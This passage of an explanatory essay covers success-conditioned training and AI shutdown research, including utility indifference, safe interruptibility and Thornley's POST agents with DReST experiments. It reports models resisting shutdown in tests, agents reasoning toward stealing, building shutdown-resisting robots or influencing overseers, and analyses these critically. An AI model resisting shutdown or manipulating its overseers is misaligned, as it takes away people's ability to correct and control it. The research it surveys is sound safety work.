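Plain text generation has no such gap. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the result is always that text plus the token. All the randomness in a run comes from the model's own choices, which training can reproduce, so M is exactly 1. M is also 1 with a tool that always returns the same output for the same input, such as a calculator. But when an agent searches the web or calls a server that may be down, its situation includes things it did not choose, and M can be much larger.

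*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which describes an agent that answers questions about the weather by writing and running code, shows how a filter can select for luck. Its developers kept a run only if the answer earned full credit and no infrastructure failed. They kept runs where the model fixed an error in its own code, but when a question had more than two eligible runs, they preferred those with fewer execution errors. It is reasonable to exclude infrastructure failures the model didn't cause, such as a broken server, but the resulting agent has no successful examples of coping with them.

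Even when M is 1, the bound limits only the distance from π₊, so it does not guarantee an improvement on π₀. In the two-armed bandit, π₊ gains only 0.00005 over π₀, so the bound guarantees that the trained policy beats π₀ only if Δ is below 5 billionths. The bound is also looser for long outputs, because Δ adds up across tokens. An excess loss of 0.0001 per token over 1,000 tokens allows a difference of 22 percentage points.

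### High thresholds favour volatile actions

Many tasks give a score rather than a pass or a fail. Russo shows how to turn scores into successes without changing the goal. Developers rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then label each run a success with probability equal to its rescaled score. The probability of success then equals the average rescaled score, so all the results above still apply.

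For Plans A and B from the first section, this means a loss of 500 becomes 0 and a gain of 12 becomes 1. Plan A then counts as a success 98% of the time and Plan B 99.5% of the time. An agent that began by choosing the two plans equally often would now choose B 50.4% of the time, a tiny shift in the right direction.

Developers more often pick a threshold and call every run above it a success. If only returns above 11 count, Plan A succeeds 98% of the time and Plan B never does. The copy always chooses A, and its average return falls from 5.68 to 1.76. Russo gives an exact formula for the effect of such a substitute criterion:

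gain from the substitute / gain from faithful labels = √(Ĩ/I) × correlation

Ĩ is the action-influence under the substitute criterion, and the correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two criteria. A substitute helps if it separates the actions more sharply than the true goal does and still ranks them in roughly the same order. For Plans A and B, the substitute separates the actions 129 times as sharply, but the correlation is −1, so using it produces a loss 129 times as large as the gain from faithful labels.

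In Russo's larger example there are 100 arms with rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine ordinary arms average 0.5 but are volatile, usually paying close to 0 or close to 1. One special arm averages 0.9 and rarely strays far from it. The behaviour policy picks all arms equally often. Russo draws the ordinary arms from a range of shapes. If they all have the shape in the middle of that range, one round of copying gives these results:

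| What counts as success | Share of choices going to the special arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before any copying | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The special arm gives a reward above 0.8 in 92% of attempts, compared with 30% for an ordinary arm, so the moderate threshold identifies it well. It gives a reward above 0.99 in only 1.5% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for an ordinary arm. In this version, the threshold starts to do harm at about 0.97. Rawat describes the same fault in return-conditioned policies, which in a stochastic environment choose actions that sometimes give very high returns over actions with a high average return.

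A developer who keeps the top 1% of runs sets a high threshold. This is safe if the best runs come from good decisions, but in a volatile environment many of them will come from bad gambles that happened to succeed.

### Earlier negative results

Two papers from 2022 reached much gloomier conclusions about copying success. They do not contradict Russo's theorem, because they asked different questions.

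Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wanted to know when a return-conditioned policy is optimal, and not only better than the policy that produced the data. They prove that with unlimited data its shortfall from the best policy is at most

ε(1/α + 3)H²

for a suitable choice of target return. H is the number of steps in a run, each with a reward between 0 and 1. ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and α is the share of recorded runs that reach the target. If the environment is deterministic, the target equals the best achievable return and some recorded runs reach it, the policy is optimal. Otherwise the guarantee weakens quickly. For a 10-step run with ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.3 if a tenth of the runs reach the target. If only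 a hundredth do, the bound exceeds 10, the largest possible return, and so guarantees nothing.

Two of their examples show where Russo's guarantee applies. In one, a safe action always pays 0.99, while a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. (They leave the probability general, and 0.01 is an illustrative value.) The behaviour policy picks each action half the time and averages 0.5. Only the gamble can return 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles and averages 0.01. Russo's guarantee does not cover this case because the criterion for success is not the true goal. With faithful labels, the copy would take the safe action 99% of the time.

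In the other example, every run has a return of 0 or 1, so asking for a return of 1 matches the true goal. The behaviour policy takes a good action 1% of the time, and that action succeeds 99% of the time. It takes a bad action the other 99% of the time, and that action succeeds 1% of the time. The two actions contribute equally to the successes, so the copy picks each half the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues count this as a failure, since the copy succeeds in 50% of runs and the best policy in 99%. But the behaviour policy succeeded in only about 2%, so a single round multiplied the success rate by about 25, as Russo's identity predicts.

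Their paper also identifies a weakness unrelated to luck. In one deterministic environment, good returns are so rare that a learner needs on the order of 10^(H/2) trajectories of H steps to find a useful target, or about ten billion for a 20-step run. Methods that learn the value of individual steps avoid this because they can join the good beginning of one run to the good ending of another. Return-conditioned policies cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data.

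*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) studied agents with many goals. Developers of such agents reduce the data they need by relabelling, which counts a run that aimed at one goal but reached another as a success for the goal it reached. Suppose that going left leads to goal L 70% of the time and to goal R otherwise, and that going right does the reverse. An agent that goes left for L and right for R succeeds 70% of the time. If it pursues both goals equally often, its pooled data contain as many lefts as rights. Among the runs that ended at L, 70% went left, so an agent trained to copy those runs goes left for L only 70% of the time and succeeds in 58% of runs.

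This copy is better than the pooled behaviour, which reaches L in half of all runs, so Russo's theorem holds. But it is worse than the policy the agent already had for L, because pooling discarded the record of which goal the agent was pursuing in each run. More rounds do not help, since the next pool is again half lefts and half rights. In Eysenbach and colleagues' example, the loss is about 13%.

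With a single goal there is nothing to pool, and they note that repeated exact copying then reaches the optimal policy. For several goals, they correct the flaw by dividing out the pooled policy. In the example above, the agent would then go left for L every time. The median gain from this correction was only 3% on standard test tasks, but 149% when they skewed the tasks towards some actions and 62% when they skewed them towards some goals. The size of the flaw therefore depends on how unbalanced the data are.

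### Repeated rounds and limited data

Developers often repeat the process, collecting new runs from each improved policy. Russo shows that if they take only one small training step before collecting new runs, the method becomes REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that follows the gradient of the success rate. Russo left open whether repeating full rounds of training eventually reaches the best policy.

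Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a broad class of decision problems, repeated exact rounds of copying successful attempts converge to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. An action with probability zero stays at zero in every later round. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) had already proved a similar result in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, for a method with a different name but the same update.

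Convergence can be slow. In the two-armed bandit, each round multiplies the odds of choosing arm 2 by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. Closing 90% of the gap takes 148 rounds, whereas a learner that estimated the two success rates could switch to the better arm at once. For longer problems that discount later rewards, Brun and Sun show that the number of rounds to come within ε of the best policy grows at most as a power of 1/ε, but the exponent can be arbitrarily large. They see the slowness as partly an advantage, because the policy never changes abruptly.

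Repeatedly copying successful attempts is less reliable when the policy takes the desired outcome as an input. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022), Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues give a very simple stochastic environment in which such a method never converges to the optimal policy. The method does converge to an optimal policy in deterministic environments, according to *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025).

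All these guarantees for repeated rounds assume that developers have infinitely many runs in each round and a model that can fit them perfectly. Real batches are finite, so a round can lower the success rate. If developers copy 1,000 successful runs from the two-armed bandit, there is more than a one in three chance that most of them came from the worse arm, and the success rate then falls slightly. Brun and Sun leave open how many runs each round needs. Small batches are especially risky when a good action is rare, because a batch may contain no successes from it. A model that fits such a batch exactly will drop the action, and later rounds cannot bring it back.

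## Agents designed to leave the chance of shutdown out of their plans

Some AI safety researchers want an agent to ignore the possibility that its plans will fail because people switch it off. An agent that could achieve more by staying on has a reason to resist shutdown. Leaving the chance of shutdown out of its plans removes that reason, but can also make the agent careless about behaviour that leads people to switch it off.

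Let g be the chance of shutdown, U_on the value the agent expects if it keeps running, and U_off the value it expects if it is shut down. If U_on is larger than U_off, the agent can raise its full expected value by lowering g, provided that doing so takes few resources. Designers can remove the incentive to lower g by compensating the agent for shutdown so that U_off equals U_on, or by making it plan as if g were zero or a fixed number that its actions cannot change.

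The evidence that language models resist shutdown is mixed. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 resisted in 2% of runs or fewer, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake in the test, so it provides little evidence about an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe.

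### Planning as if shutdown will never come

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show how to make an agent act as if some event Z were impossible. An agent that disbelieves in Z values a policy by its average reward R over the runs in which Z does not happen, written V(R | not Z). Designers can get the same behaviour from an agent with accurate beliefs by paying it a fixed reward c whenever Z happens. Its expected reward is then

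c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × V(R | not Z)

If the agent cannot influence P(Z), its actions affect only the last factor, so it ranks policies exactly as the disbelieving agent would.

In their example, a robot gives wristbands to concertgoers who look like adults and later earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Staff check 1% of people at random, correct any wrong wristband and fine the robot 1. The robot earns about 0.50 per person if it judges ages honestly and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives one to everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke make it ignore the possibility that staff will not check, so it expects them to correct every mistake. Extra wristbands would then bring fines and no extra sales, so the robot judges ages honestly.

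The proof does not cover events that the agent can influence, and a capable agent can often influence its own shutdown. If c is 0 and staying on is worth 10, cutting the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10% raises the agent's expected reward from 5 to 9. For changes of this kind, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a corrective reward, which the agent receives when its goal changes from R to R′:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

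V*(R) is the most the agent could still have expected under its old goal, and V(R′) is what it expects under the new one. If an agent expects 50 more from running and nothing after shutdown, it receives 50 at shutdown, so it has no reason to prevent or hasten shutdown. Until then, it pursues its old goal as if no change were coming.

The size of the payment is easy to get wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that pays the agent what it would expect to earn once it reaches the point where someone can press the button. If the agent expects 8 from there but 10 from a route that avoids the button, a payment of 8 still leaves it a reason to avoid the button. The paper suggests paying what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

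Holtman proposed a related design in 2020. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that Armstrong's and Holtman's agents both behave as if they were certain to stay on, which gives them no reason to keep their shutdown mechanism working. They also make long-term investments even when they will probably be shut down before collecting the returns. Given a choice between earning $1 today and $3 tomorrow, such an agent waits for the $3 even if it has a 99% chance of being shut down tonight, because it ranks the options by their success-conditioned value. With that chance of shutdown, waiting is worth only 3 cents on average. AIXI, a theoretical agent that a later section covers, grows confident of its survival without being designed to.

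### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) wanted the same indifference in how an agent learns. In their setting, operators sometimes interrupt the agent by overriding its actions, and the agent should learn what it would have learned without the interruptions. Otherwise, it might learn to avoid places where operators tend to step in. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) name two suitable algorithms, Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA.

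Q-learning and ordinary SARSA both estimate an action's value from its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it, while SARSA uses the value of the action that comes next. Suppose a robot can take a short route past an operator who turns it back half the time. Going on from there is worth 10, turning back is worth 0, and a longer route that avoids the operator is worth 8. Q-learning values the short route at 10 and keeps using it, but SARSA values it at 5 and learns to take the longer route.

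The value of 10 is too high as a forecast, because the robot will average only 5 on the short route. Orseau and Armstrong's approach accepts that error so that the robot does not avoid its operator. The approach depends on the interruption replacing one of the robot's actions. If the operator ended the run instead, no next action would be available, and ordinary Q-learning would count the lost reward, so the robot would learn to avoid the operator.

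In 2017, Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms in a small simulated world. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed shutdown, but A2C learned to resist it. A2C is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly according to the rewards that followed them. Thornley and colleagues note that safe interruptibility does not work with such methods, which developers also use to train language models. Safe interruptibility also ensures only that training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent could still generalise badly and resist shutdown after deployment.

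### No preference between runs of different lengths

Thornley's own design makes the agent plan as if it cannot change the chance of shutdown. He proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Preference here is defined purely by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

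An agent that makes money might always choose a two-step run that earns $1,000 over a two-step run that earns $1, but choose at random when offered either of them alongside a one-step run that earns $5. No single utility scale can represent these choices, because the one-step run would need the same utility as two runs with different utilities. Thornley compares the agent to someone who always prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint but has no settled preference between either and pistachio. He wants the agent's preferences to be incomplete in this way because earlier theorems show that agents with complete preferences usually have a reason to cause or prevent their own shutdown.

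Deployed agents rarely choose between options whose length is certain. An agent may try to resist shutdown and fail, or it may allow shutdown and nobody presses the button. Almost every realistic option therefore gives some probability to every length, and POST alone does not determine what the agent will do. Thornley first uses assumptions about consistent choice, including one that rules out circular preferences, to prove that the agent prefers one option to another only if both give positive probability to exactly the same lengths.

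He then assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. If you are happy for a spinning wheel to pick your ice cream flavour, you have no reason to bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel. He applies this to shutdown times to get a condition he calls *Neutrality*. Under this condition, the agent always chooses option X over option Y if X is at least as good given every possible shutdown time and better given at least one.

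Suppose an agent with the badly chosen goal of making paperclips can either allow shutdown or use resources to resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one, with a 90% chance of the short run. If it resists, it makes 0 in a short run and 2 in a long one, with a 90% chance of the long run. Resisting makes more paperclips in expectation, 1.8 against 1.2. But allowing shutdown makes one more at each length, so a neutral agent allows it. Thornley argues that resisting nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have put toward its goal, so the same reasoning applies in almost every situation.

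Neutrality does not settle cases where one option is better for a short run and the other for a long run, such as the choice between $1 today and $3 tomorrow. To cover these, Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. Let u_l(X) be the expected utility of option X given that shutdown comes after l steps. An ordinary agent chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ P(l | X) × u_l(X)

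while an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ chooses the one with the highest value of

Σ w_l × u_l(X)

The weights w_l are the same for every option. Thornley builds them into the utility scales, but we write them separately to make the comparison clearer. Designers set them by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles, such as an even chance of an extra dollar in a short run and an even chance of an extra dollar in a long run. To prove the condition, Thornley repeatedly moves utility from one length to another in amounts that leave the agent indifferent, until one option is at least as good as the other at every length and Neutrality applies.

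The agent can know that its actions affect shutdown, but that knowledge does not influence its choices. Unlike Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, it can still allow for a high risk of shutdown. It takes the $1 if 99% of the weight is on shutdown tonight, and invests if only 1% is.

### Work or Steal

The reasoning that leads a neutral agent to accept shutdown can also lead it to behave badly. In Thornley's example, an agent that aims to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it adds another $100 either way, but theft makes early shutdown very likely.

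| | Work | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Balance if shutdown comes early | $1 | $2 |
| Balance if shutdown comes later | $101 | $102 |
| Chance of early shutdown | 1% | 99% |
| Expected balance | $100 | $3 |

The neutral agent steals because theft pays $1 more no matter when shutdown comes. Adjusting the weights does not help, since Steal pays more at both lengths. Even if the later earnings were $1 million, the agent would give up a 99% chance of them for an extra dollar.

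Thorstad compares this kind of reasoning to the argument that you should not pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you did not pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar objection by pointing out that the taxpayer is assumed to prefer staying out of jail, while a POST-agent has no corresponding preference for running longer. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but the agent's user does care whether it keeps running and would lose $97 on average.

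One of Thornley's three points in defence of the design is that any agent whose goals do not fully match ours will sometimes do things we dislike. That is true, but the design causes the theft here. This agent has exactly the goal its designers chose, and an ordinary agent with the same goal would work instead of stealing.

He also argues that the damage is limited because the agent lets people shut it down afterwards. This is an advantage over an agent that steals and then resists shutdown. But shutdown doesn't undo harm already done, so the argument is much weaker when a single action could be disastrous.

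His third point is that people can retrain the agent after shutting it down. If they teach it to count theft as a cost of $2, stealing yields $0 in a short run and $100 in a long one, and the agent works. A modest penalty is enough because it only has to exceed the $1 gain from theft. Thornley expects designers could remove all the bad effects of recklessness by repeating this process. That seems too optimistic, because someone has to notice each kind of misconduct, usually after it has happened. The process suits frequent, small harms but gives little protection against rare, severe ones.

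### Accidents, evidence and good news

A neutral agent can still take care to avoid accidents. In Thornley's "Cross or Wait" example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road at once or wait for a gap. If it crosses, it has a 50% chance of getting hit and doing no work. Otherwise, it does one unit of work in each of four steps. If it waits, it loses the first step but safely does one unit in each of the other three. Shutdown comes at the fifth step either way. Crossing yields 2 units on average and waiting yields 3, so the robot waits. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so a collision does not change the length of the run and counts like any other loss.

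This protection would disappear if accidents triggered the shutdown signal. Suppose the owner immediately shuts down any robot that a car hits. Almost every robot that crossed and was shut down late must then have crossed safely, so given a late shutdown, crossing is worth nearly 4 and waiting only 3. Given a shutdown after the first step, waiting earns nothing and crossing cannot earn less. The neutral robot would therefore cross, because the late-shutdown cases exclude almost all the collisions. Its designers would need a way to disable a damaged robot without sending the signal.

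The length of a run can also be evidence about the agent's abilities. In another of Thornley's cases, the paperclip agent thinks that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the next step. Allowing shutdown is worth 1 in a short run and 3 in a long one, while resisting is worth 0 in a short run and 10 in a long one. Neutrality no longer rules out resistance, and Neutrality+ with equal weights requires it, because resisting totals 10 across the two lengths and allowing shutdown totals 4.

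Thornley expects this to cause little trouble. Surviving after a weak attempt to resist is even better evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a weak attempt, which would probably fail. Surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goal. As the agent learns more about its abilities, these effects fade while the drawbacks of resisting remain. These predictions are reasonable, but they depend on what future agents will believe, and nobody has tested them on agents trained to satisfy POST.

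The agent may also try to make good news coincide with a late shutdown. Suppose it has earned $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. After a bad result, it earns nothing more and shutdown comes late. After a good result, shutdown will probably come early, but the agent will earn another $3 if it does not. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only after a good result. Its average balance would still be $2 in runs with an early shutdown, but would rise from $2.50 to $3.33 in runs with a late one, because a larger share of those runs would follow good results. A neutral agent would therefore build the robot if doing so were free.

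With equal weights, the agent would also not build the robot if it cost more than about 42 cents. Once it has seen the coin, it again has no reason to pay for resistance, so it must commit itself in advance. Thornley adds that it would choose the cheapest way to do so, which would probably be easy for people to notice.

### Training agents to be neutral about length

Thornley and colleagues train agents with a reward they call DReST, short for *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*. The agent repeatedly plays the same small grid game, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. In run i, a coin of value c earns

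λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, after ten runs a length the agent has chosen seven times is rewarded at 0.81 times the normal rate, and one it has chosen three times at 1.23 times. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses every length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

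They score an agent's neutrality by the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, the entropy is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. They score usefulness by the share it collects of the coin value available at the length it chose. In their first experiment, they trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, all in the same grid. These simple agents stored a separate rule for each situation and did not have to generalise to a new grid.

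Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained agents on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written descriptions of a similar choice and tested it on 1,000 others with larger coin values.

| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
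|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, same grid | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| | DReST | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new grids | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new grids | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama, new prompts | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | DReST | 1.00 | 0.97 |

DReST taught agents to vary the length of their runs, and the effect carried over to new grids and prompts. PPO agents trained with DReST scored lower on usefulness in training than those trained with the ordinary reward, but higher in new grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

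Designers of real agents may not know m, the most an agent could collect at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore removed the division by m and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 when the varying coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A neutrality score of 0.5 means the agent chooses the less common length about one time in nine, which the researchers think is random enough for the argument to work.

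Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model 100 prompts that offered a way to influence a human overseer's decision about when to shut it down. In their example, leaving the overseer alone gave 21 coins after an early shutdown and 46 after a late one, with a 90% chance of the early one. Influencing the overseer gave 8 coins after an early shutdown and 30 after a late one, but raised the chance of the late one to 75%, so the expected total was 24.5 coins instead of 23.5. A neutral agent would never choose to influence the overseer. The model trained with the ordinary reward chose to 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47% of the time.

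That is a large drop, but a model that answered at random would choose influence about half the time. DReST had just trained this model to choose at random between a short run and a long one, and it may have answered at random here too. Thornley argues that competent agents will not also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. The test does not support that prediction, though such a small model may not be competent in his sense.

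None of the grid experiments included chance events, so they did not test Neutrality or Neutrality+, which concern options with uncertain lengths. The usefulness score also would not reflect the recklessness in Work or Steal. It compares each result only with the best possible result at the same length, so stealing would score 1 and working 0.985. Cullen and colleagues plan to test Neutrality+, use larger environments, and compare how well POST and alternative conditions carry over to situations unlike those in training.

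## Arguments about when it is right to consider only the cases where a plan can work

Thornley's neutral agent steals because it compares its options separately for early and late shutdown, even though its choice affects which happens. But people often ignore possibilities without harm. Someone choosing which film to see tonight can ignore the chance that the cinema is closed, because then every film would be an equally bad choice.

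### A test for leaving cases out

Divide the possible states of the world into a set K that the planner keeps and a set L that the planner leaves out. Considering only K is harmless if

- the choice cannot affect whether the true state is in K, and
- every option has the same expected utility in L.

To prove this, let k be the probability of K, and let U(a | K) and U(a | L) be the expected utility of option a in each set. The full expected utility of a is

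V(a) = k × U(a | K) + (1 − k) × U(a | L)

Because the choice cannot affect k, the difference between options a and b is

V(a) − V(b) = k [U(a | K) − U(b | K)] + (1 − k) [U(a | L) − U(b | L)]

The last bracket is zero because the options do equally well in L. So if a does better in K, it has the higher full expected utility for any k above zero.

Suppose a card player will lose unless the next card is an ace, and the chance of drawing one is 10%. If the ace comes, attacking wins 80% of the time and defending wins 20%. Attacking therefore wins 8% of games overall and defending wins 2%, so the player can assume the ace will come.

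A player choosing between attacking and defending would be wrong to assume a win, because the choice affects the chance of winning. Suppose attacking wins 10% of games and earns 15 points per win because the victory is quick, while defending wins 60% and earns 10 points per win. A loss earns nothing. Attacking looks better if the player counts only wins, but it averages 1.5 points per game, while defending averages 6.

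Assuming the ace will come can also lead to a bad choice if the options have different payoffs when it does not. In poker, calling a bet might gain $100 with the ace and lose $20 without it, while folding gains and loses nothing. If the ace has a 10% chance of coming, a player who assumes it will come calls the bet and loses $8 on average.

*Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (Esponda and Vespa, 2023) discusses a closely related rule, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. In its example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either yellow or blue. A player bets on either "red or blue" or "yellow or blue" and wins $10 if the ball drawn matches the bet. A blue ball wins under both bets, so the player should choose as if the ball will not be blue.

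### Playing to your outs

Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrows the term "out" from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where it means a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose anyway, so they should work out which draws would make a win possible and plan for one of them, even if it is unlikely.

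This advice passes the test if the player cannot change the order of the deck and a narrow loss is no better than a heavy one. It also assumes that the player gives up nothing by continuing. If winning is worth $200 and going home now is worth $5, the player should concede once the chance of winning falls below 2.5%, but a player who considers only the games that can still be won will never concede.

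Ladish was writing about the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity, which he thinks people should approach as a good Magic player approaches a losing game. People who work on this problem sometimes divide the future into scenarios where things go well whatever they do, scenarios where nothing helps, and scenarios where effort could change the result. It is tempting to plan only for the scenarios where effort matters most. But if the choice cannot affect which scenario is true, the exact comparison is

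V(a) − V(b) = Σ P(s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)]

where P(s) is the probability of scenario s and u(a, s) is the utility of option a in it. This is weighting by impact. Each scenario counts in proportion to its probability and to the difference that the choice makes there.

Suppose a technical project would raise the chance of a good outcome by 40 percentage points in a scenario with a 5% probability, and a policy project would raise it by 10 points in a scenario with a 30% probability. If neither has any effect in other scenarios, the technical project raises the overall chance by 2 points and the policy project raises it by 3. Someone who looked only for the scenario where effort makes the most difference would choose the technical project.

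### Comfortable improbabilities

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to planning on favourable assumptions. A character named Amber learns that her plan to secure a company's drones will probably fail. She suggests assuming that the bad news is false, since she can win only if it is. Coral, who understands security, replies that a person might do this once in a lifetime, but that doing it more than once is "sheer madness".

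Coral's reason is that the probabilities multiply. If a planner makes five assumptions, and each has even odds given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

The planner is then preparing for a world that has only a 3% chance of being the real one. Yudkowsky, who later called such assumptions "comfortable improbabilities", thinks people who make them rarely keep track of how many they have made.

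He also warns that the plan may do harm in the likely worlds, where its assumptions fail, for example by taking money and people away from more realistic work. Suppose there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five assumptions hold, and the plan gains 10 if they do and loses 1 otherwise. On average it loses about 0.66, and the gain would have to exceed 31 to make the plan worthwhile.

A 3% chance that all five assumptions hold does not by itself make a plan a bad choice. If every available plan needs the same five assumptions and all do equally badly without them, the 3% applies to every plan and does not change their ranking. Yudkowsky's objection is strong when some other plan needs fewer assumptions or does less damage if they fail. This is probably the usual case, since doing nothing is nearly always possible and avoids the harm of a reckless plan.

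Ladish agrees that people should not plan on comfortable improbabilities, but distinguishes them from things that must go right in any successful plan. Suppose avoiding disaster requires both a new technical method and an agreement between companies. A researcher can reasonably work on the method even if the agreement is unlikely, because the method only helps if the agreement happens. By the test above, this is right as long as, without an agreement, the research does no harm and the researcher has nothing better to do. Ladish adds that people who have no outs should look for some rather than settle for the closest thing to one.

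Several commenters on Ladish's essay were not satisfied. One pointed out that a Magic player can list the outs, but nobody knows them all in real life. Planning for a known out may therefore ruin chances that the planner has not noticed. Suppose a known out has a 10% chance of appearing. A bold plan wins half the time if it appears and never otherwise, so it wins 5% of the time. A patient plan wins only 20% of the time if the out appears, but it also wins 5% of the time without it, in ways nobody has foreseen, for a total of 6.5%. The bold plan would be better only if the patient plan's chance of winning without the out were below about 3.3%.

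Another reader worried that a hundred people playing to different outs would work at cross-purposes. The reader who raised the issue of unknown outs added that it is much easier to find a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so even a few reckless people could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern, but thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He was more worried that constant pessimism discourages people from looking for good plans at all. Pessimism may have this effect, but people can keep up their morale without assuming that unlikely things are true.

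### Believing in one's own success

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who attempts something difficult should believe they will succeed. For example, a violinist who wants a place in a leading orchestra may know that most people who try do not get one. Every failed audition is evidence that she will not either. If she weighs that evidence as a neutral observer would, she may give up too soon, whereas confidence would help her continue.

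David Velleman connects plans with belief for a different reason. He argues that people can organise their lives around an intention because forming it settles what they will do. On this view, a violinist who does not know whether she will join an orchestra can want to join one and plan to audition, but she cannot, strictly speaking, plan to join.

Backup plans are a good reason to prefer agnosticism, which here means believing neither that one will succeed nor that one will fail. Suppose a teaching qualification would cost the violinist 10 and be worth 50 if her orchestral career fails, but nothing if it succeeds. With a 60% chance of failure, the qualification is worth 30 on average, so she should get it. If she believes she will succeed, it looks like a waste of 10. She cannot safely leave out the cases where she fails, because the qualification is useful only in those cases.

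A defender of confidence could answer that the violinist can believe she will succeed while admitting that she might be wrong. But the mere possibility of error justifies only small precautions, and getting the qualification is a large one. The defender could also suggest that she use probabilities when protecting herself against failure and rely on her belief the rest of the time. She would then need a rule for when to use each. If her doubts count when she decides whether to get a qualification, it is hard to see why they should not count when she decides whether to quit, which the belief was supposed to help her decide.

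Velleman objects to agnostic planning because letting people plan things they do not expect to do would let them make several incompatible plans to improve their chances of carrying out at least one. A traveller who doubts that he will reach Chicago tonight could plan to fly there and also plan to have dinner in New York. Michael Bratman answers that such plans should be conditional. Someone who is unsure whether he can move a log from his driveway can plan to go to work if he moves it and to have a tree company remove it if he does not.

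Conditional plans remove the contradiction, but they make the main plan and the backup look equal in status. The violinist practises every day to make an orchestral career happen, rather than waiting to find out whether it is possible, and she will teach only if that career doesn't happen. Her main plan seems better described as unconditional, with only her backup conditional. She can then be fully committed to a goal without believing that she will reach it.

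### The winner's curse

People also make the opposite mistake of failing to condition when they should. In a *common-value auction*, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows its value. For example, several oil companies might bid for the right to drill in one place, each with its own estimate of the oil there. The company with the highest estimate will usually win, and its estimate is probably too high. This is the winner's curse, which resembles the optimizer's curse but arises from competition between bidders.

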